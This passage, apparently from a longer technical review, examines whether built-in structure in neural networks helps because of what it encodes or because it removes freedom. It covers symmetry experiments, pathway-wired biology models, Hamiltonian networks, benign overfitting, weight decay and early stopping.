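The content has to matter in one sense. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 implies that, averaged over all possible tasks, every learner does equally well on inputs it was not trained on. Take three yes/no features again, with eight possible inputs and 256 labellings. Suppose a learner is trained on the four inputs whose third feature is "no" and is built to ignore that feature. It gives each unseen input the label of the training input with the same first two features. In the 16 labellings where the third feature is irrelevant,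 it labels every unseen input correctly. In the other 240 its accuracy on unseen inputs averages 46.7%, which brings the average over all 256 to exactly 50%. A learner built to reverse the label whenever the third feature changes is also fully correct in 16 labellings and also averages 50%.

Evans, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, take the theorem as a reason to tailor algorithms to particular problems. The theorem implies that no constraint or form of weight decay helps on every task. But the capacity explanation could still hold for the tasks people study, which are nothing like a uniform sample of all labellings. For instance, if most real tasks depend on only a few inputs at a time, almost any sparse network might do well on them, however its connections are arranged. Only experiments can settle whether the arrangement matters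 on these tasks.

### A misaligned symmetry as a control

In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, Ahmed Adly compared the two explanations on an artificial task with an exactly known symmetry. Each input is a point in a flat ring, and its label depends only on its angle. The ring is divided into 2n equal sectors with alternating labels, so rotating a point by 1/n of a full turn leaves its label unchanged. Adly varied n, the order of the symmetry, from 1 to 12. At order 12, the ring has 24 sectors, each 15° wide. Adly also flipped 5% of the training labels at random.

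Five versions of the same network, each with 1,185 weights, learned the task:

- a plain network;
- a plain network with weight decay;
- a symmetric network, which processes all n rotated copies of an input and averages the outputs;
- a misaligned network, which does the same but multiplies every rotation angle by 0.7, so that at order 12 it rotates in steps of 21° instead of 30°;
- an augmented network, which averages over the correct rotations during training but processes each test input only once.

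The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried eight sizes, doubling from 50 to 6,400.

| Order | Symmetric | Plain | Weight decay | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | not reached | 6,400 |
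| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached | not reached |

At order 12 the symmetric network needed 16 times fewer examples than the plain one, close to the factor of 12 that theorems about invariant kernels suggest. To summarise all the orders, Adly plotted the logarithm of each network's saving, relative to the plain network, against the logarithm of n. A slope of 1 means the saving grows in proportion to n. The slope was +1.28 for the correct symmetry, −0.04 for weight decay and −0.77 for the misaligned network. For the correct symmetry, it was still between 1.12 and 1.24 when Adly replaced 10% to 30% of the training labels with labels from an asymmetric rule.

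These results are weaker evidence for content than they seem. The interval for the slope of +1.28 runs from 0.92 to 2.05 if we treat every entry in the table as exact. Adly calculated a wider interval, which allows for variation between training runs, from a smaller replication with new random seeds. The slope in that replication was only +0.47, and the interval, from −0.63 to 1.72, includes zero. At order 12, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples in the replication and the plain one 3,200, a factor of 2 instead of 16. The slope also depended on the target accuracy, falling from 0.96 at 70% to 0.14 at 85%.

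Doubling the training set at each step gives only a rough measure of the saving, so Adly also tried a finer grid of sizes. This gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. The finer grid covered only orders 4, 6 and 8, and the plain network never reached the target at order 8, so the result doesn't establish even the sign of the slope. Another weakness is that Adly switched to the relative slope after seeing the data. The original plan was to test whether the symmetric network would need fewer examples as n rose, but it needed more because the task gets harder. The paper therefore describes the study as exploratory.

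Adly did not fully test weight decay either, using only one strength, 0.001, in the main experiment. Adly chose it after a pilot at order 6 because it gave the weights about the same overall size as those of the symmetric network, not because it gave the best accuracy. But the slope of −0.04 makes weight decay look better than it was, since it leaves out orders 8 and 12, where the network never reached the target.

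The misaligned network is the most interesting control, but it doesn't really impose a constraint of equal size. Twelve rotations in steps of 21° stop at 231° and do not form a group, so averaging over them doesn't make the network invariant to anything. Instead, it weakens the pattern that the network has to produce, shrinking an output that repeats every 30° to about a tenth of its size. The network's poor results therefore show that averaging over the wrong rotations can obstruct learning, but not that lost freedom is useless in general.

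Its negative slope is also uncertain, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48. The slope is negative mainly because all the networks tie at orders 1 and 2. From order 3 to order 8, the misaligned network's disadvantage shrank from 16-fold to fourfold. The interval excludes zero when the misaligned symmetry is compared with the correct one (0.79 to 3.26), but not when it is compared with no symmetry.

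The augmented network never reached the target at order 3 or above in the main experiment. When Adly also averaged its outputs over the rotations at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly, with identical validation scores throughout 245 pairs of training runs. The match was guaranteed because Adly's augmentation averages the outputs for the rotated copies before computing the loss, as the symmetric network does. Nothing in that training requires the output for a single copy to be correct. Ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy, so the augmented network's failure without test-time averaging is not evidence against ordinary augmentation.

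### Weight sharing without symmetry

Some theory supports the capacity explanation. In *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks with Equivariance*, Behboodi and Cesa (2024) study networks that apply a convolution, then a simple nonlinearity, and then average over positions. They prove an upper limit on the gap between test and training error that depends on the size of the weights and the number of examples, but not on the number of pixels. They then ask whether sharing weights in some other pattern would give the same limit.

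For three pixels, the weights of a convolution form the rows (w₁, w₂, w₃), (w₃, w₁, w₂) and (w₂, w₃, w₁). Suppose we scramble the order within the rows, for example to (w₂, w₁, w₃), (w₃, w₁, w₂) and (w₁, w₃, w₂). Shifting the input no longer shifts the layer's output to match, but each row still uses each weight once, and the limit is the same. But if a row adds all three weights together and applies the sum to a single pixel, the limit can be √3 times as high.

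Locality also lowers the limit, but the proof does not require the pixels in a patch to be neighbours. With overlapping 3 × 3 patches on a 12 × 12 image that wraps round at the edges, each pixel belongs to nine of the 144 patches, and the main term of the limit falls to √(9/144), or a quarter. Patches of nine pixels scattered across the image would lower the limit just as much, provided that no pixel belongs to more than nine patches.

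But all this concerns only the gap between training and test error, which was also the same for the true and the random constraint in the ten-weight example. A network with scrambled sharing may be unable to fit the task at all, in which case both errors are high and the gap is small. Behboodi and Cesa saw a milder version of this in their experiments on photographs. Networks restricted to low-frequency filters had smaller gaps because they fitted the data less well, and their test accuracy was lower.

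The content of a constraint can matter a great deal even when the lost freedom is exactly equal. Shakerinava and colleagues shuffled the pixels of digit images after randomly shifting them. This left the convolutional network's weights and sharing pattern unchanged, but the network then did far worse than a plain fully connected one.

### Networks wired by biology

In biology the outcome has often been different. A pathway is a set of genes or proteins that biologists have found to work together, and databases such as Reactome and KEGG list thousands of pathways. Many networks for predicting disease connect each gene only to units that stand for its pathways, which typically removes 97% to 99% of the possible connections. When such a network predicts well, its designers usually credit the biology.

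Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested 15 published models of this kind against randomised versions. They kept the number of genes in each pathway but chose the genes at random, then trained both versions on 20 random splits of the data. For models that work on graphs, they replaced the known links with random ones. The randomised version was significantly better for three models (PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG), and the other twelve showed no significant difference.

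| Model | Predicts | Score | True pathways | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathGNN (graph) | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
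| GraphPath (graph) | Cancer status | Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.878 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The C-index is a similar measure for survival times, and R² is the share of variance the model explains.

Thirty different randomisations of each of five models gave much the same scores, so a lucky shuffle doesn't explain the result. The true pathways didn't clearly help to identify relevant genes either. Among DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 for the randomised version.

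The PASNet test could have missed a modest benefit from the true pathways. It used data on only 464 patients, and the score varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.067. If the scores of the two versions varied independently, 20 splits could not rule out a benefit of about 0.03. The averages can also hide large differences between cancers. MPVNN scored higher with the true pathway for liver cancer (0.710 against 0.598) but lower for colorectal cancer (0.651 against 0.746).

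The paper's title also claims more than this comparison can show. If true and random wiring do equally well, sparsity may be what helps, or neither sparsity nor biology may make much difference. Caranzano and colleagues did vary the sparsity in five models, removing between 60% and 99% of the connections at random. In two of the models, a different sparsity level beat the one the pathways imposed, but the researchers chose the best level using the test data.

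Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, predicted inflammatory bowel disease from the protein-coding parts of people's genomes. A network whose connections followed KEGG pathways, with 25,503 weights, had an AUC of 0.758. A dense network with 6.5 million weights reached 0.743, so sparsity seems to have helped a little. But a network with no pathway layer reached 0.753, so the pathways added very little.

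Evans and colleagues found a clear benefit from using the true connections on a different problem, predicting how a drug changes gene activity in a cell. Their network passes signals along a graph of known interactions from drugs to proteins and from proteins to genes. It did 24% better on average with the true graph than with a randomised one (95% interval 11.4% to 40.1%). The randomised version still beat standard graph networks, so part of the advantage came from the architecture and part from the biology.

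Even here, the randomisation changed more than the biology, because it kept the total number of links but not the number attached to each protein. The random graph therefore also lost the original's highly connected proteins. Still, content could plausibly matter more in this task because the graph determines which genes a drug can affect and by what route, and the network has no other description of what the drug does. In the pathway models, every gene's measurement goes into the network directly and many genes carry overlapping information, so a random group of genes may work nearly as well as a real pathway.

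Studies of wiring copied from brains also disagree. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) compared networks wired like the human brain with randomly connected ones in six task environments and found no significant difference in prediction. *Brain topology improved spiking neural network for efficient reinforcement learning* (2024) reported that brain-derived wiring did much better than random wiring with the same number of connections on four simulated control tasks. However, that wiring had already done better than two other brain-derived candidates, while the random wiring had not gone through any such selection.

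### When the benefit comes from another part of the prior

Even when true structure clearly helps, people can credit the wrong piece of it. A Hamiltonian network learns the energy H of a mechanical system as a function of its positions q and momenta p, and calculates the motion from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Any motion that follows these equations keeps H constant. Hamiltonian networks predict the motion of pendulums and similar systems much better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly, and researchers commonly attribute this to energy conservation.

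Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the parts of this prior separately in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They trained models on simulated pendulums linked by rods or springs, then measured the error of predictions 20 times as long as the training sequences. Among models with equal prediction errors, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs.

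This is possible because a Hamiltonian network conserves the energy it has learned, which may be wrong. Suppose a mass on a spring has true energy (q² + p²)/2, but the network learns (1.1q² + p²)/2. If the mass starts at q = 1 with p = 0, the learned energy stays at 0.55. The true energy rises from 0.5 to 0.55 as the mass moves to q = 0, an error of 10%.

The equations also preserve areas in the space of positions and momenta, a property called symplecticity. Gruver and colleagues trained the neural ODE with a penalty for violating this property. Even at the best strength, the penalty barely changed the prediction error.

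Most of the benefit came from a much simpler assumption, that the rate of change of position is velocity (dq/dt = v). A neural ODE normally has to learn how both position and velocity change, but with this assumption built in, it only has to learn the acceleration. This brought neural ODEs close to Hamiltonian networks on many systems, and Hamiltonian networks without the assumption did much worse.

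A gap remained for pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration. The gap vanished for spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complicated. So the rest of the advantage seems to come from having an easier function to learn.

The distinction matters in practice because the velocity assumption still holds when friction or motors change a system's energy. On simulated walking robots, Hamiltonian networks had trouble fitting even the training data and did worse than plain neural ODEs, while neural ODEs with the velocity assumption did best. But for a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, the plain neural ODE beat both structured models, perhaps because those were harder to train.

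### Controls for a convincing study

Most studies of structured networks don't include the comparisons needed to separate the effect of a constraint's content from the effect of lost freedom. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a review of biology-informed networks, counted 56 papers that compared their model with traditional methods, 54 that compared it with uninformed networks, and only 22 that compared it with another biology-informed design.

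The basic control is a false constraint that removes as much freedom as the true one. For pathways, that means randomly reassigning genes to pathways many times, while keeping the number of genes in each pathway and the number of pathways for each gene. Where possible, shuffling the data instead of changing the model is cleaner, as Shakerinava and colleagues did with pixels, because the architecture and the number of weights stay the same.

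Researchers should also use weight decay as a control, tuning its strength on validation data at every training-set size. They should give all versions the same computation at test time and give an augmented network a separate loss for each transformed copy. If the prior has several parts, they can remove each one separately and also add it to a plain model, as Gruver and colleagues did with the velocity assumption.

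Training error is worth reporting alongside test error, because the gap between them makes it hard to recognise a constraint that narrows the gap mainly by fitting the training data worse. In the ten-weight example with noise of variance 4, the random and the true constraint both have a gap of 0.4, but the training error is 4.7 with the random constraint and 3.8 with the true one.

Researchers also need to choose the measure before they see the results, and to decide how large a difference would matter. Otherwise a finding of "no significant difference" between true and random structure may only mean that the study had too few patients.

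## Weight decay and early stopping in networks that already have structure

Most structured networks are also trained with weight decay, early stopping or both. When the labels are noisy, these measures often matter more in a strongly structured network than in one with little structure, even though structure already limits overfitting. A large model with little structure can fit every noisy label exactly and still predict well, whereas a strongly structured model that fits them exactly can have a far higher error than it would with weight decay or early stopping.

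### How an exact fit can be harmless

In the ten-weight example with 20 examples and noise of variance 1, the best weight decay gave an excess risk of 0.333. If we add 10,000 weak, independent features with variance 0.001 and no effect on the label, many weight vectors fit all 20 labels exactly. The shortest of these, which gradient descent from zero would find, fits all the noise but has an excess risk of about 0.335, almost as low as with the best weight decay.

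Label noise does little damage because the weak-feature vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. Each vector has a squared length of about 10, while the dot product of two different examples' vectors is typically about 0.1 in absolute value. The model can therefore fit the error in one label along that example's weak-feature vector, and a new input picks up only about 1% of the error.

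Storing an error of r in this way takes weights with a squared length of about r²/10. The shortest exact fit therefore minimises

sum of squared strong weights + (sum of squared errors left by the strong features)/10

which is the weight-decay objective for λ = 10, divided by 10. In effect, the weak features impose a hidden penalty on the ten strong ones.

Now suppose a designer correctly recognises most of the weak features as irrelevant and removes them. The table gives the excess risk.

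| Weak features kept | Exact fit | With weight decay, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.335 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 0.333 |

With only 20 weak features, fitting the noise requires large weights, so much of the noise carries over into predictions on new inputs. The exact fit is then worse than predicting zero for every input, even though the removed features were irrelevant. Weight decay corrects this, but with all 10,000 weak features it slightly increases the error, because the implicit penalty from those features already has the best strength.

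Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Up to constant factors, the fitted noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the excess risk of the shortest exact fit. Here k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones: the square of their total variance, divided by the sum of their squared variances. If the weak directions all have the same variance, R is simply their number. An exact fit is therefore harmless only if there are far more weak directions than examples, and far fewer strong ones. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the hidden penalty may shrink the right function too much.

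These conditions are hard to meet. For an infinite list of directions that stays fixed as the data grow, they hold if the variance of the jth direction falls as 1/(j ln²j) but not if it falls as 1/j^1.1. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the corresponding results for neural networks require many more input dimensions than examples.

Learners that fit their training data exactly also differ greatly in excess risk. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learners that fitted 4,096 noisy labels almost perfectly. One feature determined the correct label and 16 others were irrelevant. The excess risk was 0.5 percentage points for a random forest, 6.4 for gradient boosting and 13.1 for a full-depth decision tree. Nikolaou's purpose-built learner had the lowest, at 0.1 points. It returns the memorised label for any input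 in the training set, and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature. All five learners store essentially the same noise, but this one uses it on fewer than 1% of new inputs.

Standard image classifiers seem to fall in between. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), fitting random labels added to CIFAR-10 raised the test error. Widening the network made this increase smaller, as expected if a wider network has more places to store noise.

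### Small filters and noisy labels

In *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation*, Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) proved that the strength of a structural prior can determine whether fitting noisy training data exactly is harmless. They studied kernel regression where each input is a ring of d values, each +1 or −1. In the simplest case, the label is the product of two neighbouring values, x₁x₂, plus noise. A convolutional kernel with filter size q compares two inputs one window of q values at a time, so the fitted function can only include interactions between values that share a window.

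A small filter is a strong prior, and here it is also correct. With 100 input values and a filter of width 8, the learner can use 12,800 different products of the inputs. With a filter as wide as the input, it can use about 10³⁰, which gives it far more directions in which to fit noise.

The theorem lets d, q and the number of examples n grow together, with q = d^β. A smaller β therefore means a stronger prior. If n grows as d² and the noise variance falls as d^(−0.6), an exact fit has

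squared bias ∝ n^(β − 1)

variance ∝ n^(−0.3 − (β/2) × min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the fractional part of 1/β. Strengthening the prior steadily lowers the bias. The variance rises and falls along the way, but its low points get higher. The two match at a threshold β*, which is 0.6 here. The next table applies the theorem to four filter sizes and compares an exact fit with kernel ridge regression at its best penalty strength.

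| β | Excess risk, exact fit | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.475) |
| 0.45 | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.40) |
| 0.6 | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) |
| 0.8 | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.20) |

Above the threshold, the penalty doesn't improve the rate. Below it, the penalised learner generally improves faster with more data. The strongest prior in the table is the best choice with a penalty but not without one. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022) reports a similar pattern for convolutional kernels on handwritten digits. Among models that fit the training data exactly, the strongest prior did best with clean labels and a moderate one did best with noisy labels.

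A second theorem shows that below β*, the best penalised learner's training error approaches the noise variance, so it fits essentially none of the noise. Above β*, its training error stays below the noise variance, so even the best learner has to fit some of the noise. Both theorems assume that the inputs are independent random signs, unlike the pixels in photographs.

### The same effect in trained networks

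Aerni and colleagues then tested the idea on networks. They generated images of 32 × 32 pixels, each with ten circles or ten crosses scattered across it, and trained on 200 of them. No shape was larger than 5 × 5 pixels. The network had one convolutional layer, took each filter's maximum over all positions, and passed the results through two fully connected layers. They flipped 20% of the training labels and varied the filter size from 5 × 5 upwards.

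With clean labels, the smallest filters had the lowest test error, and training to an exact fit did no harm. With flipped labels, Aerni and colleagues compared each network's test error at its best stopping time with its test error at the end of training, when it fitted every label. The two errors were the same for large filters, but the gap between them grew as the filters got smaller. In a version with 1,024 filters of size 5 × 5, the test error was 0.006% at the best stopping time and 3.6% after an exact fit.

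At the best stopping time, the networks with small filters had learned the shapes without fitting any of the flipped labels. The networks with large filters had fitted all of them by then, so stopping before they fitted this noise brought no benefit.

Networks with smaller filters also have fewer weights, which might explain the result instead. To check this, Aerni and colleagues added more filters to the small-filter network. With 512 filters, it has about 145,000 weights, more than the 127,000 in a network with 128 filters of size 27 × 27. It still benefited greatly from early stopping, and the network with larger filters still did not.

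Their other experiment used augmentation as the source of structure. They trained networks to recognise ten types of land use in 7,680 satellite images, whose labels don't depend on orientation, and gave 20% of the images a wrong label. They added up to 12 rotated copies of each image. More copies lowered the test error with clean labels, but with noisy labels they widened the gap in test error between fitting the labels exactly and stopping at the best time. Two orientations were enough to make an exact fit harmful. Networks stopped at the best time fitted more than half of the wrong labels with one orientation, but almost none with 12.

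This is probably because all the copies of an image share its wrong label. To fit that label, the network has to give the wrong answer for the image in every orientation, and that error is harder to confine to a single training example.

So a correct and strong prior makes early stopping or a penalty more important when labels are noisy. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, a correct constraint also helped an exact fit without noise but hurt it with noise. Physics-informed networks can also need weight decay in addition to their equation penalty. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) proved in *On the convergence of PINNs* that weight decay stops these networks from overfitting through enormous derivatives, if the strength of the decay falls slowly enough as the amount of data grows.

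### Choosing when to stop

Aerni and colleagues chose the stopping time using the true test error, so their results show the most that early stopping could achieve. In practice the choice depends on validation data, which may also have noisy labels. If a random 20% of the validation labels are flipped, a true error of e appears as 0.2 + 0.6e. On average this keeps the networks in the right order, but it makes the differences between them harder to see. If we hold out 40 of the 200 images, a network with an error of 0.006% and one with an error of 3.6% would disagree on only one or two of them, so we could easily miss the best time to stop.

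Nikolaou proposes selecting a model without validation labels by training each candidate on two separate halves of the data and choosing the one whose predictions differ least between the two. On 15 real datasets with added label noise, the gap between the chosen model's error and the best candidate's was 60% smaller than with ordinary validation. The method can fail if some candidates underfit, because a model that ignores the data also makes very stable predictions.

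Early stopping and weight decay both shrink weights most in low-variance directions, but early stopping separates low-variance from high-variance directions more sharply. Suppose we set both so that they shrink the weight in a direction of variance 0.01 to about 9% of its least-squares value. In a direction of variance 1, weight decay then leaves the weight 9% below its least-squares value, while early stopping leaves it less than 0.01% below. This difference helps to explain a theorem in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). On every linear problem that meets the theorem's assumptions, the excess risk of suitably stopped gradient descent is at most a constant times that of weight decay. On some problems, the excess risk of gradient descent falls much faster than that of weight decay as the data grow.

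*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) cites an earlier result that early stopping, at the best stopping time, has at most 1.69 times the risk of the best weight decay. This bound leaves room for weight decay to do better. The paper also identifies a setting where the best weight decay penalty is nearly optimal and early stopping generally is not.

For classification, the case for early stopping is stronger. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that on some noisy problems, any model that fits the training data exactly needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. But neither early stopping nor weight decay can replace built-in structure, because rotating the inputs doesn't affect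 either one.

### What weight decay does in modern training

Weight decay limits complexity in linear models. It often has a different effect in large networks, many of which contain normalisation layers that rescale signals to a standard size. Doubling the weights that feed into such a layer doesn't change the network's output, so shrinking them doesn't make the function any simpler.

Shrinking the weights changes how fast the network learns. If the weight vector has length 100 and a training step at right angles to it has length 1, the step turns the vector by 0.57°. If weight decay has shrunk the vector to length 50, the same step turns it by 1.15°. The effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector.

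D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that nearly all of weight decay's benefit comes from this kind of effect on training. They first studied image classifiers trained with many passes over the data. Weight decay didn't stop these networks from fitting every training label, but it did lower their test error. Networks that ended with the same training loss and weight vectors of the same length could have different test errors, depending on the learning rate earlier in training, so the size of the final weights can't explain the benefit.

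D'Angelo and colleagues note that the usual classification loss can keep falling towards zero as long as the weights grow, and that the gradients then vanish too. Weight decay limits this growth, so the loss levels off above zero and the gradients from individual examples stay noisy. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs change less when the weights change slightly. In line with this, test error depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay strength, and on one set of images it was lowest when that product was about 0.005.

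Language models often train on each piece of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test loss in a small language model even without weight decay, yet weight decay still lowered the training loss. When they removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate to reproduce its effective learning rate, the whole loss curve matched that of the run with weight decay. This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In a common 16-bit format, training without weight decay broke down partway through, so weight decay also stabilised training.

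*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the match more precisely. Once the effective learning rates agreed, the loss curves with and without weight decay differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference from changing only the random seed. The match depends on the architecture. In related tests with imposed weight lengths, removing one type of normalisation and holding the adjustable scales of another constant increased the mismatch from 0.0023 to 0.018.

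The effect of weight decay on training stability also depends on the architecture. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, 2026) tracked the sharpness of the loss, its curvature in the steepest direction. During training, sharpness normally rises to a level set by the learning rate and then oscillates around it. Weight decay slowed the rise in both convolutional and fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, it then mainly damped the oscillations. In a fully connected network, enough weight decay made the sharpness settle at about 80, below the 99.98 predicted by the standard formula.

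### When weight decay does limit overfitting

Weight decay seems useful as an explicit regulariser for language models that train repeatedly on the same text, although D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that it never is. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) and tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The best strength was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights and 3.2 for models with 600 million or more, compared with the usual 0.1. Performance kept improving with model size at the tuned strengths but eventually worsened at the usual one.

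In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula in which each repetition of the data adds a penalty to the loss. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut that penalty by about 70%, but increased the loss when models saw each text only once. They kept the learning rate the same, so the stronger weight decay presumably also changed the effective learning rate. The experiment shows that weight decay reduces overfitting in this setting, but doesn't identify the mechanism.

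A further experiment, in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), combined weight decay with a structural constraint. Language models have one weight matrix that turns tokens into vectors and another that turns vectors back into predictions, and the constraint forces the two to be equal. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on a billion tokens of repeated text. The table gives the lowest validation loss for two batch sizes (the number of text sequences the model processes at each step).

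| Version | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices, no weight decay on them | 2.971 | 3.064 |
| Shared matrix, no weight decay on it | 2.971 | 3.061 |
| Separate matrices with weight decay | 2.951 | 3.050 |
| Shared matrix with weight decay | 2.946 | 3.030 |

The constraint alone did almost nothing. Adding it to weight decay lowered the loss by a further 0.005 with small batches and 0.020 with large ones. These differences are small, but they suggest that structure and weight decay can complement each other. Small batches also seem to regularise, because they make the gradients noisier.

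Built-in structure is hard to compare with weight decay because weight decay may improve a plain network by limiting its complexity, changing its effective learning rate or stabilising its training. The same weight decay strength can also have different effects in convolutional and fully connected networks. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the learning rate and weight decay together, separately for each architecture.

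### Structure, weight decay, early stopping and augmentation compared

| Method | What it assumes | What it removes | How people tune it | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in structure | The task obeys a particular rule | Every function that breaks the rule, or for a soft constraint, most of the freedom to break it | Choice of rule, and penalty strength if it is soft | A hard constraint causes an error that more data cannot remove. Enough data can outweigh a soft one. |
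| Weight decay | The right function does not need large weights | Freedom in directions that the data determine weakly. In normalised networks it mostly changes the effective learning rate. | Validation error, jointly with the learning rate | It shrinks the useful part of the function along with the noise, and the model underfits. |
| Early stopping | Training learns the useful patterns before the noise | Whatever the network would have learned later | Validation error during training | Training ends before the network has learned slow but useful patterns. |
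| Augmentation | Transformed examples keep their labels | Most of the dependence on the transformation, at least near the training data | Choice and range of transformations | The network trains on wrong labels, such as a 6 turned upside down and still labelled 6. |

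## How the benefit changes with more data and pretraining

The argument for replacing structure with data follows from the ten-weight example. With noise of variance 1, a true equal-weights constraint lowers the excess risk by 0.45 with 20 examples but by only 0.00045 with 20,000. If the weights are slightly unequal, the constraint also adds an error that doesn't shrink with more examples. Few constraints are exactly true of real data, so people who expect to have plenty of data might reasonably leave them out.

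A true constraint doesn't reduce accuracy at any sample size, and it may also reduce computation. The relative saving in data doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Even with 20,000 examples, least squares would need ten times as much data to match the constrained learner. Whether that matters depends on how small an error the task requires.

These debates often confuse three quantities: the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error, the computation it needs to reach that error, and the error it ends up with when data and computation are both plentiful. A constraint can improve one of them and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

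### The bitter lesson and vision transformers

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) summarises this as the claim that large enough models can learn structures such as symmetry on their own.

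A year later, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It has much less built-in locality than a convolutional network, though it keeps some structure because the same weights process every patch. Trained on about a million images, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After a first round of training (pretraining) on large general datasets of 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

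### A rotation-equivariant network on nine image datasets

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) studied how the benefit of rotation equivariance varies with the amount of data. They started from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with 50.3 million weights, and built a version that applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. Sharing weights between orientations reduces the total to 8.4 million, although both networks pass 768 features to the final layer.

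They trained both networks three times on each of nine datasets, which ranged from 3,300 to 262,000 images. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest and gives validation accuracy in per cent. "Augmented" means that the standard network trained on images rotated by random multiples of 90°.

| Dataset | Standard | Augmented | Equivariant | Standard, pretrained | Equivariant, pretrained |
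|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 56.1 | 47.0 | 71.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.1 | 16.0 | 57.0 | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Office-Home | 54.7 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 87.8 | 86.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 54.8 | 42.7 | 67.8 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8 | 25.1 | 38.5 | 67.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 64.1 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Food-101 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
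| PCam (tissue) | 83.2 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

Without pretraining, the equivariant network was more accurate on every dataset, by 10.26 points on average. The gain tended to be smaller on larger datasets. A line fitted to the nine results is

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives 13.9 points at 10,000 images and zero at about 267,000.

The break-even point is only a rough estimate because it lies just beyond the largest dataset, where the equivariant network was still ahead. The datasets also differ in much more than size, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than shrinking a single dataset would. Leaving out FGVC-Aircraft reduces the slope from 9.72 points to 6.23.

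If we measure the gain as the share of errors removed instead of in percentage points, its rank correlation with dataset size weakens from −0.82 to −0.57, and a correlation of −0.57 is not statistically significant with nine datasets. For example, equivariance removed 31% of the errors on Food-101, one of the largest datasets, nearly as much as the 35% on Oxford Pets, the smallest.

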